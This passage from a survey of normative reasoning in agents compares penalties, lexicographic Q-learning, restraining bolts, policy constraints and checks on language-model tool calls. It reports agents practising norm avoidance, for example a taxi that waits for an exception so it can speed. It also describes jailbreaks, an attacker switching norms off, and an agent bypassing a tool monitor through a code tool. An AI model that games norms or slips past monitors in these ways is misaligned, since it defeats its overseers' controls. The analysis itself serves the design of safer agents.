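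When rewards are bounded, a large enough penalty will make the agent put compliance first. If the best and worst courses of action differ by 100 points and the agent knows what each action will cause, any penalty above 100 per violation is enough. If outcomes are uncertain, the penalty may have to be larger. Suppose one route earns 5 points more than another but carries a 1% risk of a violation. A penalty of 101 lowers the agent's expected score by only 1.01 points, so it takes the risk, whereas under lexicographic selection it would not. The two methods agree once the penalty exceeds 500. An agent with finitely many states and actions has finitely many fixed policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in expected violations between them. A penalty larger than the range of rewards divided by this difference is always enough, provided that the agent discounts rewards and violations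 in the same way.

Alcaraz also describes work by Rodríguez Soto and colleagues that combines individual and ethical objectives in a single reward while giving priority to the ethical ones. The objection to penalties is therefore mainly practical. The designer has to find the right penalty, which changes whenever the rewards or the risks change. A very large penalty also makes learning harder. If the penalty is 10,000 points, an error of one percentage point in the estimated probability of a violation changes an action's estimated value by 100 points, as much as the taxi's reward for picking up its customer.

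A single Q-value also has only one discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 50 that is 20 steps away counts for about 6, so an agent would accept it for an immediate reward of 10. A separate Q<sub>V</sub> lets the designer discount rewards but not violations. Alcaraz recommends this for tasks that end, so that distant but unavoidable violations count in full.

Another idea is to multiply the reward by zero after a violation, but Alcaraz points out that this would benefit an agent whose reward was negative. It also makes two violations no worse than one.

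Lexicographic selection is equivalent to an infinitely large penalty, so the agent will give up any amount of reward for the slightest reduction in expected violations, even if that reduction is only an estimation error. If learning has left two equally compliant actions with Q-values of 0.999 and 0.998, strict selection discards the second, however much more reward it would bring.

### AJAR, a forerunner that trades values against rewards

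Alcaraz and colleagues had earlier developed AJAR, a framework for training agents to respect moral values. After every action, a separate judge for each value evaluates the agent's behaviour. The judge has a set of arguments for and against the behaviour, selects those that apply in the new state, and determines which to accept. Its score is the number of accepted arguments for the behaviour divided by the number accepted for or against it. If there are none of either kind, the score is ½.

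For example, a judge for environmental sustainability might have the argument that the agent produces high emissions. If no other argument applies, the score is 0. A second argument, that the agent rarely switches the device on, can defeat the first without itself counting in the agent's favour. The score then rises to ½.

AJAR combines the judges' scores with the task reward, using a formula the designer chooses. Suppose the formula is an average and all the numbers lie between 0 and 1. An action with a task reward of 1 and a moral score of 0.3 gets 0.65, while one with a task reward of 0.5 and a moral score of 0.7 gets 0.6, so the agent learns to prefer the first. If the designer doubles the weight of the moral score, the weighted averages are about 0.53 and 0.63, and the agent learns to prefer the second.

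Alcaraz considers such compromises acceptable in ethics but not for norms, where compliance should not depend on the size of the reward. AJAR also has only one judge per value, so people who disagree about a value cannot confront each other's arguments.

### π-NoCCHIO: stakeholders judge what the agent has done

π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz's own architecture, takes its judges from AJAR and its two Q-functions from Neufeld. It also uses several stakeholders, as the Jiminy advisor does, but they judge the state that an action has produced instead of deciding beforehand which actions are legal. They therefore don't have to estimate what an action might cause. The learning agent does this through its Q-values.

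Each stakeholder has a model, or avatar, which Alcaraz writes as a tuple ⟨ℒ, C, ℛ, M, getArgs⟩. ℒ is the logical language, C contains constitutive norms, and ℛ records which arguments attack which. M specifies which constitutive norms the stakeholder considers relevant to each regulative norm, and getArgs builds arguments from the facts. After every action, the judge goes through these steps for each regulative norm:

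1. It translates the new state into facts, such as "on the road" or "stopped".
2. Each avatar builds the arguments that it considers relevant to the norm.
3. The judge combines all the arguments and attacks and computes the grounded accepted set. If the status of the norm is still undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders can settle arguments that attack each other.
4. It returns −1 if the norm belongs to the accepted set and the agent has not complied with it. Otherwise it returns 0.

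The sum of these numbers is the violation signal from which the agent learns Q<sub>V</sub>. Suppose the taxi has stopped on a city road, next to an almost empty car park. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception to the ban on stopping. The police avatar replies that the exception does not apply when there is parking nearby, which it defines as a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. No argument attacks this reply, so the exception fails, the ban applies and the judge returns −1. The taxi is not moving, so it complies with the speed limit and the total is −1.

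If the ranking cannot settle a dispute, the judge treats the norm as not applying. A stakeholder can therefore free the agent from a norm by raising an objection that the other stakeholders can't defeat, unless the ranking puts one of them first. A more cautious designer could reverse this default for norms that protect people from serious harm.

The simple version treats all violations as equal. Alcaraz suggests giving each norm a weight or learning a separate Q-value for each norm and ranking them.

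The agent needs the avatars only during training, so the designer can remove them before selling the taxi. This keeps the stakeholders' reasons private and saves computing time, although the arguments are quick to evaluate. Alcaraz's program took an average of 6 milliseconds to find the grounded accepted set for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the avatars to find out which norms applied at the time and whether the taxi violated them, but they would not necessarily learn why its Q-values led to a violation.

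A human operator can also override the judge by marking a norm as "on" or "off" in the agent's state. The program overrides norms at random during training so that the agent learns to respond. Alcaraz warns that an attacker could misuse this feature to switch norms off, and suggests excluding the most sensitive norms from it.

#### The tolerance margin

Alcaraz adds a tolerance margin δ for designers who find strict selection too rigid. The agent keeps every action whose Q<sub>V</sub> is within δ of the best available value, then takes the one with the highest Q<sub>R</sub>. In the earlier example with Q<sub>V</sub> values of 0, −1 and −0.2, a margin of 0.3 allows the first and third actions, as Neufeld's threshold of −0.3 did.

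A threshold and a margin give different results when violations are unavoidable. If the best action has a Q<sub>V</sub> of −2, no action passes a threshold of −0.3, so the agent takes one of the actions with the fewest violations. A margin of 0.3 would still allow actions down to −2.3. It would also stop the agent from rejecting an action because of a tiny error in its estimates.

The margin applies to each decision, not to the whole trip. Q<sub>V</sub> assumes that the agent will minimise violations after the current step, but an agent with a margin can take another small risk at the next step. Ten decisions that each add 0.2 would add two expected violations in total, even though each is within a margin of 0.3. To limit the total, the agent would have to track how much of its allowance it has used.

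### Results on a ten-by-ten grid

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a grid of 100 squares, each of them road, pavement or wall. A taxi chooses one of four directions and one of two speeds, and earns 100 points for taking a passenger to a building. It loses 1 point for a slow move, 0.5 for a fast one, and a further 10 for hitting a wall. One passenger waits on the road. Another can board at a parking space, but this deducts 5 points because the passenger has to walk there.

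Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The avatars of the taxi company and the police debate the exceptions. Each agent trained for 2,000,000 steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor. Alcaraz then observed a separate run.

| Variant | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic version | Reward of 77 out of a possible 79 |
| B | Moves are free until the taxi has a passenger, and collecting one earns points | Best possible reward of 140.5, without violations |
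| C | An operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The agent complied with the override |
| D | A shortcut crosses one pavement square | An agent with a margin of 1 took the shortcut and committed one violation, while the strict agent did not |

The agent in variant A falls two points short because it knows only which block of five steps it is in. It cannot tell exactly when morning, which has different exceptions, will end, so it takes a step back before collecting its passenger.

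The results show that the parts of the architecture work together, but only in a very small test, with three norms, two stakeholders and so few states that the agent can keep a table with a separate value for each action in each state. Alcaraz compares the strict agent with the tolerant one, but not with an agent trained on a fixed penalty or with a run-time supervisor, so the tests do not show that two Q-functions work better than these simpler methods. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, suits larger environments, but Alcaraz leaves it to future work.

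### Norm avoidance

The agent achieves its perfect score in variant B by exploiting an exception to the speed limit. In the evening, a taxi with a passenger counts as late and may drive fast. Moves carry no penalty until the taxi has a passenger, so the agent waits for evening, collects its passenger and drives fast, without committing a violation. Its reward is consistent with 45 points for the passenger and 100 for the delivery, minus half a point for each of nine fast moves. Nine slow moves would have left it with 136 points, so it keeps its customer waiting to gain 4.5 points.

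This is norm avoidance, in which an agent complies with the wording of a norm by arranging for the norm not to apply. Alcaraz compares it to people who adopted a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns to be allowed outside. It differs from reward hacking, where an agent exploits a reward that doesn't properly capture the designer's purpose. The taxi does deliver its passenger, but in a way the speed limit was meant to prevent.

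Q<sub>V</sub> cannot capture norm avoidance because there is no violation to count. An agent that minimises violations has an incentive to look for exceptions, since they let it earn more reward without lowering Q<sub>V</sub>.

#### When is it acceptable to use an exception?

Alcaraz's definition covers acts that would violate a norm if there were no exception. There are two possible excuses for such an act:

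- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent has no fully compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent caused the exception while taking a compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have avoided causing it.

As printed, the definition counts an act as norm avoidance unless both excuses hold. This is too strict, because the two excuses describe different causes. Alcaraz's test cases make sense only if one excuse is enough.

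The agent also needs to tell whether it caused an exception, so it learns another Q-value, Q<sub>D</sub>, which predicts whether an exception to a norm will arise. Alcaraz holds the agent responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. The taxi that waits for evening is responsible under this definition because it could have collected its passenger in the morning.

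#### Three remedies and six tests

Alcaraz proposes three versions of lexicographic selection, each with a longer list of priorities than Neufeld's. All three put minimizing violations first and maximizing reward last.

- **Lex** adds one priority in between, which is to avoid using exceptions that the agent itself caused.
- **Lex-C** then tries to reach as many goals as possible, and to reach them by the most compliant route, even if an exception applies.
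- **Lex-O** has the same order as Lex-C but excuses an agent that caused an exception while pursuing a goal in a compliant way.

Alcaraz tested these on six small decision problems in which every action has a certain outcome.

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Versions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, and there is no other route | Drive on the pavement, which the exception allows | all three |
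| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| A household may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount of shared energy | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | all three |
| The same household has used less because it shared energy with neighbours | Share the energy, then buy some | Lex-O |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Leave on time instead of waiting to become late | all three |
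| The tram waits at a busy stop to serve more passengers | Keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | all three |

An agent that considers only rewards gets one of the six problems right, Lex four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. When a method rated several paths as equally good, Alcaraz counted the worst of them, which makes the test stricter. But Alcaraz designed both the remedies and the problems, and each problem has only a handful of states. A better test would use problems written by someone else, or the taxi world in which the behaviour first appeared.

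The remedies might go too far in the taxi example. Suppose roadworks have made the taxi late. Lex-C and Lex-O prefer the most compliant way to reach the goal and rank reward below compliance. Since the taxi can still reach the building at normal speed, it would never use the exception for late taxis under either method, although the exception exists for exactly this case. It would use the exception under Lex. The designer could solve the problem by defining the goal as arriving on time, so that driving at normal speed no longer achieves it.

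An agent can also be responsible under Alcaraz's definition simply because it did its job. The exception to the speed limit arises when the taxi has a passenger in the evening. A taxi whose first request of the day comes in the evening could prevent the exception by refusing the customer, so it is responsible if it accepts. A better definition would compare what the agent did with what a taxi would normally do, but then someone has to specify what is normal.

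### Norms as constraints on the whole policy

A designer can also treat a norm as a condition that the whole policy must satisfy. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a robot that cares for an elderly person. Its mission is to remind the person to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast, and it earns more reward for finishing sooner. But breakfast should usually follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. The person may also linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas argue that a reward that balances all this is difficult to design, so they express the norms in logic instead of including them in the reward.

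Their logic can describe probabilities and the order of events. A formula might require, for instance, that the robot gives the medication after breakfast with a probability of at least 0.95. The problem is then to find the policy π with the highest total reward among those that satisfy the formula ψ:

maximise V<sub>π</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>) subject to s<sub>0</sub> ⊨<sub>π</sub> ψ

Here s<sub>0</sub> is the initial state, and V<sub>π</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>) is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it follows π. The second part means that ψ holds in s<sub>0</sub> under this policy. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so a program can calculate the probability and compare it with the requirement.

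Makarova and Abbas adapt policy improvement, a standard technique that starts with some policy and repeatedly replaces its choices with better ones. Their method takes the norm into account at every improvement, and they prove that it reaches a local optimum, though not necessarily the best compliant policy overall. A method of this kind can get stuck. Suppose the cleaning robot may vacuum at night only after closing the doors, and its current policy is to do neither. Closing the doors without vacuuming wastes time, and vacuuming with the doors open violates the norm. If the method changed only one choice at a time, it would never reach the policy of doing both, which is compliant and worthwhile.

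The probability requirement gives the designer more control than a count of violations. A robot that minimises expected violations might give up much of its reward to lower a risk from 1% to 0.9%, whereas with a constraint the designer can specify that 1% is low enough. Makarova and Abbas concede that such numbers can seem arbitrary, but point out that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's components.

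If no policy satisfies a strict constraint, the agent has no second-best option, whereas lexicographic selection always produces a choice. Makarova and Abbas do not yet deal with conflicts between norms. They illustrate their method on small sample problems, so its performance on larger ones remains unclear. Alcaraz also objects that the method requires the agent to learn and store the probability of every transition between states, which is unrealistic in large environments.

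### Restraining bolts

Ordinary Q-learning has difficulty with norms about the order of events, because the current state may not show what happened earlier. For example, a robot that has to disinfect a mop between two flats needs to know whether it has done so since leaving the first. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) address such norms with a "restraining bolt", a technique named after a science-fiction device. They express the norms in a temporal logic for finite sequences of events.

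The agent and its restraining bolt can perceive different features of the world. The cleaning robot might perceive its position and the dirt on the floor, while the bolt, set up by the building's management, monitors the time and the noise level. Neither needs to interpret the other's data. The robot learns from rewards for its own task and for conforming to the bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues show that, under general conditions, the agent can learn to meet the bolt's requirements as far as possible.

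In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan adapt this technique to social, legal and ethical norms. They penalise violations rather than reward compliance, so an agent lacks the ν-BDI agent's incentive to activate norms just to comply with them. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe a normative restraining bolt as a list of conditions that count as violations, combined with a numerical punishment for them. The 2024 case studies include exceptions, obligations with a time element, and contrary-to-duty obligations.

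The punishments raise the same problem as the taxi's penalty of 40. In the 2024 version, designers had to set them by trial and error, which made it difficult to give one norm priority over another. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) therefore uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective. An algorithm then selects the weights, and the resulting "ordered" bolts have formal guarantees about minimising violations. This weakens the case against penalties, since a penalty can respect priorities if an algorithm calculates it instead of a designer guessing it.

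### Norms that arrive after training

Suppose the residents ban use of the lift after midnight, but the cleaning robot was not trained with this norm. Its Q<sub>V</sub> contains no information about lifts, so it predicts no violations and keeps using the lift. Alcaraz points out that even an attacker who broke into π-NoCCHIO could not add a norm, because the agent would not have learned what the norm requires. The operator's switches work only for norms included in training.

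A run-time supervisor could enforce the ban that same night. The earlier restraining bolts required retraining whenever the norms changed, but Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan claim that their ordered version supports updates. Separate objectives make this plausible for norms the agent already knows, since a designer could remove one or change its priority independently of the rest. For a new norm, the agent still needs some experience of what leads to a violation.

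The two approaches could work together. A supervisor could block the lift from the first night while the robot retrains in a simulator. With the new policy, the robot would start work on the upper floors earlier in the evening, so it would no longer need the lift after midnight.

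## Norms in agents built around a language model

A cleaning robot with a learned policy needs retraining before it can predict violations of a new ban on using the lift. If the robot ran on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, a resident could tell it about the ban in a sentence. The robot wouldn't need retraining to take the ban into account, but nobody could be sure that it would comply.

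### Where the goals, plans and policy are

In an agent built around a language model, the trained model is the policy. It maps a text describing the situation to more text, much as other policies map a state to an action. Written instructions contain the agent's goals, and a memory holds most of its beliefs. The plan is the text in which the model lists its proposed steps. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as vacuum(kitchen, low) that an ordinary program carries out.

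*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) connects these agents with older architectures such as Soar. It describes a language agent by its memories, its possible actions and its decision procedure. This scheme has no separate module for norms, so a norm would be one more stored fact or instruction. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) compares these agents with BDI agents, matching beliefs with memory, desires with goals and constraints, and intentions with active plans and tool calls.

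The match is loose in two respects. A BDI agent executes the next step of its intention, whereas a language model reads its earlier plan and may write something different. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, also point out that a traditional knowledge base can store a new fact permanently, but a fact in a language model's input affects only the current session. Retraining would make the fact last, but would take far more resources. The robot would therefore lose the lift ban after the session unless another part of the agent stored it and put it back into the model's input.

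### Designs that keep a BDI skeleton

Some designers leave the reasoning to a BDI agent and use the language model for conversation. *ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) calls the BDI part an "intentional brain" and the model a "language actuator". Its approach can add the model to an existing agent without changing the agent's source code. *Let Me Talk to You!*, also by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, applies this approach to agents written in Jason, which can then understand and generate natural-language messages.

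The plans in ChatBDI remain symbolic, so a designer could still suppress the noisy ones after ten or simulate their effects as ν-BDI does. The language model adds the risk of mistranslation. If a resident types "nothing loud after ten unless it's urgent" and the model drops the exception, the agent will reason correctly from a norm that forbids loud actions even when they are urgent.

NatBDI also uses natural language in the agent's reasoning. Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, designed it partly so that developers who are not specialists in artificial intelligence can instruct the agent in ordinary sentences. This makes norms easy to write but harder to check. Normative AgentSpeak(L) finds a forbidden action by looking for its name in a plan. An agent whose plans are sentences has to judge whether "run the machine over the rug" counts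 as vacuuming, and it can get this wrong.

Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) extend AgentSpeak(L) so that a language model can generate new plans while the agent is running. This would help an agent that has an obligation but no plan for fulfilling it, but it also makes plan suppression less reliable. If the robot suppresses the noisy plans in its library only when the quiet rule takes effect at ten, the model could add another noisy plan at eleven. The agent would have to check every new plan against the norms in force.

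Designs like these are still uncommon. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) cites a recent survey that found little work on building language models into established agent toolkits.

### Four places where a norm can act

| Where the norm acts | What it changes | What a designer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | the model's general tendencies | compliance becomes more likely, even in situations nobody foresaw |
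| Instructions | the text the model reads before deciding | the model receives the norm |
| Check on the plan | which plans the agent starts | no plan that fails the check goes ahead |
| Check on each tool call | which actions the tools carry out | no call that fails the check goes ahead, provided there is no way around it |

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting those preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. This can make the model more likely to respect norms that its instructions don't mention, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will. For example, users can sometimes write a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse.

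Instructions are quicker to change than training, but the model can fail to follow them. Suppose the robot obeys the quiet rule in 99% of its decisions and makes 100 decisions a night. If the failures are independent, the chance of a night without a violation is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) propose storing norms and commitments outside the model and adding an up-to-date selection of them to its input at each step. The robot would then keep a record of the lift ban, which the residents could inspect or delete. But the selection might omit a relevant norm, and the model still has to interpret and follow the norms it receives. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper does not test it.

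Checking a whole plan before acting can stop an agent from taking the first step when the fifth would violate a norm. Nowaczyk gives the example of an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the language model outputs a possible cause and a plan to retrieve more temperature data, simulate the battery and reduce the vehicle's power if the risk is too high. A verifier compares this plan with known hazards and the operator's rules. Another module checks the details of each tool call and runs the simulation before the agent acts on the vehicle. If any check fails, the agent takes no physical action and refers the case to a person.

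This requires the model to write its plan in advance. In ReAct, a common pattern that Nowaczyk also describes, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, so there may be no complete plan to check. A robot that works this way could reach the same dead end as the supervised robot with its cleaning fluid.

A check on each tool call works much like a normative supervisor. The Pac-Man supervisor could go through five possible actions and return the legal ones, but a language model can write an unlimited number of calls, so the checking program has to wait for the model to propose one and then accept or reject it. To enforce a ban on vacuuming after ten, the program needs only a clock and the name of the tool. If every command to the motor passes through this program, the robot cannot vacuum at night, whatever the model writes. But if the robot also has a tool for running code, it might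 be able to start the motor that way. Nowaczyk recommends giving each tool only the permissions it needs.

Checking a norm such as "do not disturb the neighbours" takes more than a clock, so the designer might use a second language model as a judge. If the judge catches 95% of violations, the robot's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.05% per decision, and the chance of a night without a violation rises to about 95%. This calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If both wrongly predict that nobody can hear the vacuum cleaner through the wall, the judge will not catch the violation.

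### Norms in a software team

*Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these checks in agents that write and test software alongside people. Each is a BDI agent, written in AgentSpeak, that can consult a language model during its symbolic reasoning. For example, its plan for developing a feature applies only if the model rates the feature as feasible, and the model generates the code in one step of the plan.

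A module called the normative reasoner applies norms at three points:

- **Goals:** if a goal involves storing what users type and a privacy norm forbids this, the agent rejects or revises the goal.
- **Plans:** if one plan for a login system puts secret access keys directly into the code, the agent chooses another plan.
- **Actions:** if a badly configured library starts recording users' IP addresses, the agent detects the violation and removes them.

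The second check may come too early. A plan with the step "write the code" does not show whether the code will contain secret keys, so the reasoner can find them only after the model has written it. Dam and colleagues say that the reasoner also checks the model's output, and for this norm that check matters more than the filter on plans. The third check comes after the violation, which may be good enough if nobody has read the log, but the agent could not take back an email it had sent to the wrong customer.

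The team's members also make formal commitments to one another. If a human team leader promises in a message to review code within 24 hours, the agent translates the promise into a commitment with a condition and a required result. Breaking a commitment can automatically create another, such as a commitment to pass the task to a human reviewer.

Symbolic rules make some errors easy to find. In Dam and colleagues' sample program, a task counts as incomplete only if it is both newly adopted and under revision, although they write that either condition is enough. This rule would prevent the agent from starting a new task, but a programmer can see the mistake by reading one line. A similar error inside the language model would be much harder to locate.

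Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agent, but they have not yet implemented normative reasoning across a team or measured whether it improves the team's work.

### Reasoning about familiar norms

A check that relies on a language model is limited by how well the model understands norms. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested this understanding in five models that accept both text and images. They chose five familiar norms, including knocking before entering a room and not littering, and used GPT-4o to write six stories about each. In two stories, someone complies with the norm and is praised in one of them. In three, someone violates the norm and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. The last story involves a metanorm, which is a norm about enforcing norms, because a bystander punishes both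 the violator and the people who failed to object.

GPT-4o also turned each of the 30 stories into a four-panel comic. The models answered eight questions about every story and every comic, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had violated it. Two of the researchers had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

| Model | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
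| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| LLaMa-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five | 95.33% | 83.58% |

GPT-4o made only 3 mistakes in 240 answers about text. But six of the eight questions had yes-or-no answers, and the design of the stories made "no" the correct answer in 25 of 36 cases. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 69% on the yes-or-no questions.

The models did worst on metanorms, with a median accuracy of 75% across text and images, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations. Many of them missed the bystander who punished people for not objecting, which matters for an agent that learns norms by watching how people enforce them. The correct answer to the metanorm question is "yes" in only one of the six stories, so a model could be right five times out of six by always answering "no".

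Newer models may well do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. A more basic limitation is that the models only had to describe other people's behaviour. A model can describe the norm of knocking and still direct a robot to enter without doing so.

### Learning a norm that nobody states

Norms about knocking and littering probably appear many times in a model's training data. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn norms that don't appear there, using 48 arbitrary ones such as putting a check mark in every answer or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal".

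In one experiment, a small language model joins two others that are debating difficult exam questions. The two established members already follow a norm. The newcomer isn't told what the norm is, but it can observe the others and take part. If its message complies, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response."

A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, generated its messages. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, which edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four versions:

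- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to resemble the members' messages, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes a description of the norm and then applies it.
- **Contrastive** also compares the members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a record of what each member seems to believe about the norm.

Direct Edit was the most successful, with 61% of messages complying on average. Infer + Edit ranged from 6% to 63%, depending on which language model it used. Compliance also varied with the type of norm. Across the modules, it averaged 61% for norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, but 17% for norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times. With one combination of module and model, 62% of messages complied when they had to begin with "gramblix", but only 2% did when the required word was "zorbax".

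Direct Edit succeeds without an explicit norm, so a person has no norm to inspect or delete. Infer + Edit produces a readable description, but if the description is wrong, the module applies the mistake to every later message.

Wynn and colleagues also gave individual members personal habits that the group did not enforce. The newcomer had enough information to tell these habits from the norm, because a member without the habit still took part in the debate. But the modules that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. When the norm required a single symbol, one module described it as also requiring a second symbol and two particular words. EMIL-A's recognition module is meant to avoid this confusion between norms and regularities.

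In a final test, the newcomer was limited to 200 words, and the habits, such as opening with a sonnet, used up many of them. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback, but the models did not become more selective. The strongest model's accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half. The word limit may explain some of this drop, since it also left less room for reasoning. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it the group enforces.

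### The argument that optimisers cannot respond to norms

Wynn and colleagues hope that new architectures will close this gap. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that for language models trained with RLHF it can never close. The argument has four steps:

1. A system that responds to norms must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, however much it would gain by continuing.
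2. An optimiser puts everything it values on one scale and always takes the option with the highest score. It can therefore trade any boundary for enough of something else, and it never stops but only moves to the next-best option.
3. A language model trained with RLHF is an optimiser in a strong sense, because maximising an objective determines every one of its internal steps and outputs.
4. Such a model therefore cannot respond to norms. It can only produce text that looks as if it did.

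In Sarma's example, accuracy contributes 100 points to the score, so the system gives it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma sees the same weakness in jailbreaks, and treats a refusal as just another weight in the calculation, which the right prompt can outweigh.

The argument depends most on the third step, and the strongest reply is that this step confuses how a model came about with how it works. RLHF uses a score to adjust the network during training. When the finished model runs, it calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and a program picks one. Neither step has to calculate a reward or compare outcomes. Training might have produced a refusal that works like a reflex. Sarma makes the same distinction for humans. Evolution optimised their brains for reproduction, but they do not try to maximise reproduction at every moment. Training by itself therefore does not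 disqualify a network unless evolution also disqualifies people.

Sarma answers a related objection by noting that everything in the network still ends up as a number when the model generates text. But a number can also trigger a stop. A watchdog timer, one of Sarma's own examples, resets a computer when its software hangs, and it works by counting. Whether a particular network contains a reliable stop is an empirical question. Jailbreaks are good evidence that current refusals are unreliable, but they do not show that a reliable one is impossible.

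The second step is also too strong. If user satisfaction can contribute at most 50 points, the system in Sarma's example will never give up 100 points of accuracy for it. Sarma also rejects lexicographic selection, arguing that the agent must at some point treat its first objective as satisfied, and that this threshold implies an exchange rate between the objectives. This fairly describes Alcaraz's tolerance margin, but strict lexicographic selection has no such threshold, because it uses reward only to choose between equally compliant actions.

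Sarma recommends that qualified people verify every consequential output and have enough time to do it. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers asked ChatGPT to confirm that court decisions it had invented were real, then cited them in a brief. Sarma's advice doesn't depend on the proof, and it is sensible as long as nobody can show that a model has a dependable stopping mechanism.

#### Does the argument affect symbolic architectures?

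The second step applies directly to some of them, even though they involve no training. In ν-BDI, a valuable enough goal can outweigh any violation, and the earthquake agent made the same kind of trade-off when it supplied a hospital with poisoned water. BOID's strict priorities rule out such trade-offs. Sarma accepts that the proof does not apply to a logic-based architecture if maximising an objective does not determine all its steps.

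However, BOID would probably fail another of Sarma's requirements, that an agent must detect a threatened boundary without inference, because BOID, like NoA, finds conflicts by inference. Sarma argues that a monitor that reasons could share the faults of the reasoning it monitors, so it would need its own monitor, and so on without end. But the requirement seems too strict, since a separate monitor need not have the same faults, and a simple alarm can also fail.

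Sarma also distinguishes norms from rules and holds that no finite list of rules can capture a norm such as "do not assert anything without evidence". By this standard, the obligations and prohibitions in most symbolic architectures are only rules. Language models have an advantage over these architectures because they can apply "do not disturb the neighbours" to a situation that no rule covers, although not reliably.

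A hybrid could use a language model to interpret such norms and a symbolic module to block violations. Sarma leaves open whether a part of a hybrid that does not optimise could count as genuine responsiveness to norms, but classes external filters as management of an instrument. A module that stops the vacuum cleaner from waking the neighbours has the same effect on them whether it is part of the agent or manages it from outside. The difference matters to Sarma because it determines who is accountable. If the agent is an instrument, the people who design, deploy and operate it bear all the responsibility.

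## The architectures compared on one case

A hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a ward within 8 minutes, and it must not enter corridor A while cleaners are working there. The cleaners will be there for another 20 minutes. Route A goes through the corridor and takes 4 minutes. Route B avoids the corridor and takes 7 minutes in the first version of the case and 10 in the second. In the first version, the robot can comply with both norms by taking route B. In the second, route A breaks the ban, while taking route B or waiting for the cleaners to finish makes the delivery late.

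The case is hypothetical, and nobody has run these architectures on it. The results follow from the published definitions and a few assumptions. The robot moves in one-minute steps, and if it heads for corridor A at the start, it is inside at minute 1. A robot that learns from rewards gets 100 points for the delivery and loses 1 point per minute, so route A is worth 96 points and route B 93 or 90.

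### BOID: the order of the rules

BOID chooses goals by applying rules in order of priority. The robot has four:

- Intention: true → delivered
- Obligation 1: ordered → on_time
- Obligation 2: cleaning → ¬enter_A
- Desire: true → enter_A, because the short route saves battery power

In the first version, a BIOD agent, which puts obligations before desires, adopts the delivery, the deadline and the ban. The ban blocks its desire, and the planner finds route B. A selfish BIDO agent adopts its desire first and goes through corridor A.

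In the second version, the two obligations conflict. The agent type can't settle this, because it only ranks obligations against intentions and desires, but Broersen and colleagues also give every rule its own priority number, so one obligation always comes first. The robot also needs two belief rules about the travel times, on_time → enter_A and ¬enter_A → ¬on_time, since BOID does not apply rules in reverse. If the deadline comes first, the agent adds on_time, concludes that it will enter corridor A, and can no longer adopt the ban. If the ban comes first, the agent concludes that it will be late and takes route B. It still delivers the medicine, but only because it has a separate intention to do so, since the overridden deadline gives it no reason to go to the ward.

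The designer therefore has to rank the two obligations deliberately. One version of Broersen and colleagues' prototype applies a component's rules in the order they appear in the code, so if the programmer happened to put the deadline first, the robot would go past the cleaners.

### Normative AgentSpeak(L): a missing plan

Suppose the plan library has one plan for each route. When the cleaners start work, a Normative AgentSpeak(L) agent suppresses the plan that includes entering corridor A. It takes route B in both versions and arrives at minute 7 or minute 10.

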